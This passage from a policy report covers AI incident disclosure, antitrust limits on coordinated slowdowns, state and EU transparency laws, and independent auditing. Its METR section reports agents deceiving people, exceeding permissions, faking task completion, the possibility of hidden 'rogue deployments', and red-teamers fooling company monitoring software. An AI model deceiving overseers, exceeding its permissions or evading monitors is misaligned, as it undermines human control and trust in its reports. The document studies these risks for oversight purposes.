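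The Justice Department was more welcoming but did not offer an exemption either. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allowed cooperation on safety and invited developers to bring him their concerns. He also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. That statement is a useful precedent for exchanging incident reports, but it does not address a joint slowdown.

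Former officials disagree about how far antitrust law could accommodate agreements on safety. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement which prevents a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition. This is reasonable if the catastrophe would otherwise destroy the market, but a court would want evidence that the danger was real and that a less restrictive agreement would not have prevented it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, says that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that genuine work on safety needs no exemption.

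*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

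Guidance is currently scarce. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service on July 8, but on August 5 it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Developers could still request a letter about a narrow plan for sharing information on incidents, but the department might later withdraw it.

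The European authorities have shown no sign of offering a waiver. The EU's antitrust chief argued on September 17 that competition reduces the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A spokesman for the European Commission said companies must prove their services are safe. He knew of no approach from Anthropic about slowing down, and said the Commission would not hold such talks with one company anyway (Politis, *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*).

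Antitrust law does not stop a developer from slowing down alone. Anthropic's postponement of training for its next model in November, for example, raised no antitrust concern as long as the company decided independently. A joint delay is riskier even if no regulator objects, because private parties can sue. A lawsuit filed in the third quarter of 2026 accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Official guidance might persuade a judge in such a case but would not bind one. Until a court rules, cautious lawyers may advise developers to share less than the law allows, including fewer of the incident reports that would help their rivals most.

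## Which information should go to the public, and which only to peers, auditors or regulators?

A developer can share different information about the same failure with different people. In the earlier example, a safety filter fails when people write in an uncommon language.

| Reader | What would help | What the developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Rival engineers | Why the filter failed and how to test for the same fault | Plans for its next model |
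| Investors | Failure rates before and after the repair, measured as other companies measure them | The technical cause |
| Users | An independent expert's opinion on whether the repair works | Almost everything else |
| Regulators | The full record, including the requests that got through | Very little |

Giving some information only to peers, auditors or regulators limits what rivals and attackers learn. But someone has to decide what each reader gets, and readers who see only a summary have to trust whoever saw the rest.

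### Differential disclosure

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes differential disclosure, which means giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn how a developer builds its models, what it plans to train next and how customers use its products. Governments, rival developers and independent experts would all receive information about safeguards and about risks, such as test results and near misses.

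In cybersecurity, for example, a developer would tell only the government where its data centres are and which known flaws remain in its software. It would also tell its rivals if criminals had used malware written by one of its models, or if someone had stolen its model weights. Some information about dangerous abilities might go only to certain government agencies.

The categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a training method that makes a model behave better is both a safeguard, which the company is supposed to share with rivals, and part of how it builds its models, which it is not supposed to share. The plan has no exact rule for such cases, which include some of the lessons that rivals would find most useful.

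Only developers that contributed reports would receive them, as in the closed exchanges described earlier. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. In the earlier example of five competing developers, a company got 4 if it wrote a report like the others and 8 if it stayed silent. If staying silent also meant losing an instalment of 5, the company would be left with 3, less than the 4 it would get by writing. Someone would still have to decide whether a vague report counted as good faith.

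Investors and ordinary users would receive nothing directly. The plan could make models safer by helping engineers and officials, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between developers.

### Models that developers use internally

Customers can at least try a model that is on sale. They know nothing about one that only the developer's staff use, unless the company tells them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what companies should disclose about any model that does important work on their own research or infrastructure, even if they also sell it. The list has four categories:

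- **capabilities:** how the model differs from public ones, how it scores on a few tests of programming and research, and how much of the computing power for running models internally goes to this work;
- **usage:** what the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews;
- **safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and restricts the model, and whether it has tried to defeat those measures;
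- **governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if the model behaves worryingly.

If a company won't disclose all of this, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviour it watches for and its planned response, any large difference in ability between these models and public ones, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that humans review. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of these models changes significantly.

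The share of changes that humans review would probably be the most useful item for investors. If it fell from 90% to 30% in a year, they would know that the company was relying much more on its models to build the next ones, while a rival would learn little about how it did so. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as a change, since a corrected typo and a new training method could each count as one.

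To address the objection that disclosure could hurt a company competitively, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the details in confidence. A company could tell regulators about a new family of models immediately and the public after a short delay. It could also publish an index of its computing power instead of the actual amount. Anthropic has already disclosed comparable information, including that staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

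They accept that some figures should stay private. If a company revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its rivals might move theirs too, which would speed up the AI race.

This answer works well for most of the list, but each company would decide how much detail to put in the summary. Charnock and colleagues also think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their written reports could later be proved wrong. That is too optimistic unless someone can compare a report with what happened inside the company, which Charnock and colleagues admit is hard without access to the company's models and systems.

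### What does the law make public?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act divide information between the public and the government. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as California | Summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
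| Government only | Incidents, usually within 15 days, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Full safety framework and model reports, and incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, security and safety details, and anything the law protects | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
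| False statements | Illegal unless made reasonably and in good faith; fines of up to $1 million | The same exception; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fines for misleading the regulator, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

New York legislators replaced much of their law's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Both states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount, as *Catastrophic Liability* explains. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day be dangerous enough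 to need another law.

Congress could override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The simplest disclosure requirements help users most. When a developer releases a model in California, it must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. A hospital can then check whether the developer meant the model to give medical advice. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Few users will read these, but a hospital's procurement staff might.

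Investors also benefit from those summaries and from the ban on misleading statements. LexBlog reports that large developers in California must update their frameworks every year and publish any change within 30 days. An investor who sees that a company has dropped a danger threshold can ask why.

But the American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for statements made in good faith. New York has the same exception, according to Davis Polk. The exception protects a company that makes an honest mistake about a new technology, but it also makes misleading statements harder to punish.

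Engineers at rival companies learn the least from these laws. A company reporting an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services need only give the date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Those details would not help an engineer fix much. The EU's Code requires companies to report the root cause, but to regulators rather than to each other. From 2027, the California office must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents, which may show trends but probably won't explain causes.

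California's definition of an incident supports Tyler Johnston's view that US laws do not cover failures like those of 2026. The definition mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-ins during hacking tests caused none of these. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

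The incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal use are exempt from California's public records law (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025), so journalists can't obtain them by asking the state.

A marked redaction at least shows outsiders that a company is withholding something. In both states, a developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so a regulator can later check whether the stated reason was honest. New York requires the description only where possible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

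New York could do more than California to make reports comparable. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office could require every company to report the same few figures. Large developers will fund it, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. But neither state requires an outside audit, and MultiState reports that New York's legislators dropped the idea.

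### One questionnaire, no scores

Companies in the OECD's voluntary reporting scheme already answer the same questions. The scheme is part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 governments began in 2023. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, who said they wrote for international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own staff. Companies might therefore answer the same questions for different readers, such as diplomats or customers.

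Some participants were unsure whether to describe one model or company-wide policy, and terms such as "safety" mean different things at different companies. Leaving scope and definitions open let developers of small or open models take part, but it makes the answers harder to compare. The article suggests that each company name its intended audience and that companies use a common glossary.

It also suggests a logo for companies that take part. The logo would give users the short signal they need, but it would only show that a company had filled in a questionnaire, which a careless company can do too. A few compulsory numerical questions would help investors more, and companies could still answer the other questions in their own words without being scored.

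### How METR examined four developers

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used those models. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and a public one, the Frontier Risk Report, which covers all four companies and runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR.

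METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company tried hard to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months.

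On hard tasks, agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The most advanced models also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which made them easier to monitor.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring software. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had had access to his notes, as they do to a model's reasoning. In October, METR reported that in a similar exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Few outsiders could have discovered these weaknesses from published documents.

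Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project at METR, described its limits on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, then write questions clearly connected to that argument. For example, it asked whether the companies' models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. This requirement kept METR from asking a company to describe its whole training process, though the answer might have revealed a danger that nobody had thought of.

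Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could see all the evidence or discuss it together. The researcher working at Anthropic could not tell his manager how his tests were going. When METR could talk to other experts, they raised many new considerations that might have changed METR's questions if it had heard them earlier.

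Cotra would prefer all AI research to be public, but she expects that society will have to settle for outside auditing. Her account suggests that an easier improvement would be to let a few more independent experts see the evidence from the beginning, under the same confidentiality rules. They could object to a weak argument while METR still had time to ask another question.

The public report is also more useful for judging the industry than for choosing between companies, because the individual assessments are confidential. An investor may learn from it that AI agents are becoming harder to control, but not which of the four developers controls them best.

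METR has also reviewed individual companies. For one review of Anthropic's risk report, it read five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark which of its conclusions depend on private evidence. Readers then know where they have to trust METR because they can't check for themselves.

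### Can an auditor's verdict replace the details?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to examine leading developers routinely and proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Brundage and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly facts about one system, relying heavily on the company's own information | Best current practice, and the minimum for frontier AI |
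| 2 | More about the whole company, using more private evidence and fewer assumptions | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Still more about the company, taking less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived them in any important way | Not yet feasible |

Audit levels measure how thoroughly someone has checked a developer, but customers can easily mistake them for safety ratings. A Level 2 audit could find that a developer is dangerous, and a customer who saw only "Level 2" on a website would not know that. The auditor should therefore publish its conclusion beside the level.

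Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else could read a summary or redacted version. The auditors would examine misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of information and social harms such as addiction to AI. Because a company can change its model within days, they would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

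Such a verdict can be worth a lot to buyers while revealing very little about how a company builds its models. Suppose an auditor tests the products in the earlier market, where half were safe and buyers valued safe ones at 100 and unsafe ones at 40. The auditor passes 95% of the safe products and 20% of the unsafe ones. A product that passes has an 83% chance of being safe, so buyers will pay about 90 for it, more than the 80 it costs to supply a safe one.

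If a lenient auditor passes 70% of the unsafe products, the chance that a product that passes is safe falls to 58%. Buyers will then pay only about 75, which is less than a safe product costs to supply, so safe sellers leave the market. This happens even though the lenient auditor has seen the same confidential information and used the same label as a stricter one.

A good audit verdict can also serve investors, especially if it includes a few figures that can be compared across companies. Investors usually need more than a pass or fail, because the size of a possible loss matters to them as much as whether the company meets a standard. A verdict would help engineers at rival companies very little, but auditors who find the same fault at several companies could warn the others without naming anyone, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

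Auditors can also leak secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they saw no sensitive information.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Auditors that developers choose and pay have the same reason to be lenient as the paid testers described earlier. To reduce this incentive, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

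METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. It relies on donors instead, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR still depends on the companies for access, which they could refuse after a harsh report. Donors may also lose interest, and the investors and customers who benefit from the reports pay nothing towards them.

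An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

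The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying. AI developers could still copy the whole arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting a regulator assign the auditors. Assigning them at random would be harder, because few people can audit a frontier developer and many of them have worked for one.
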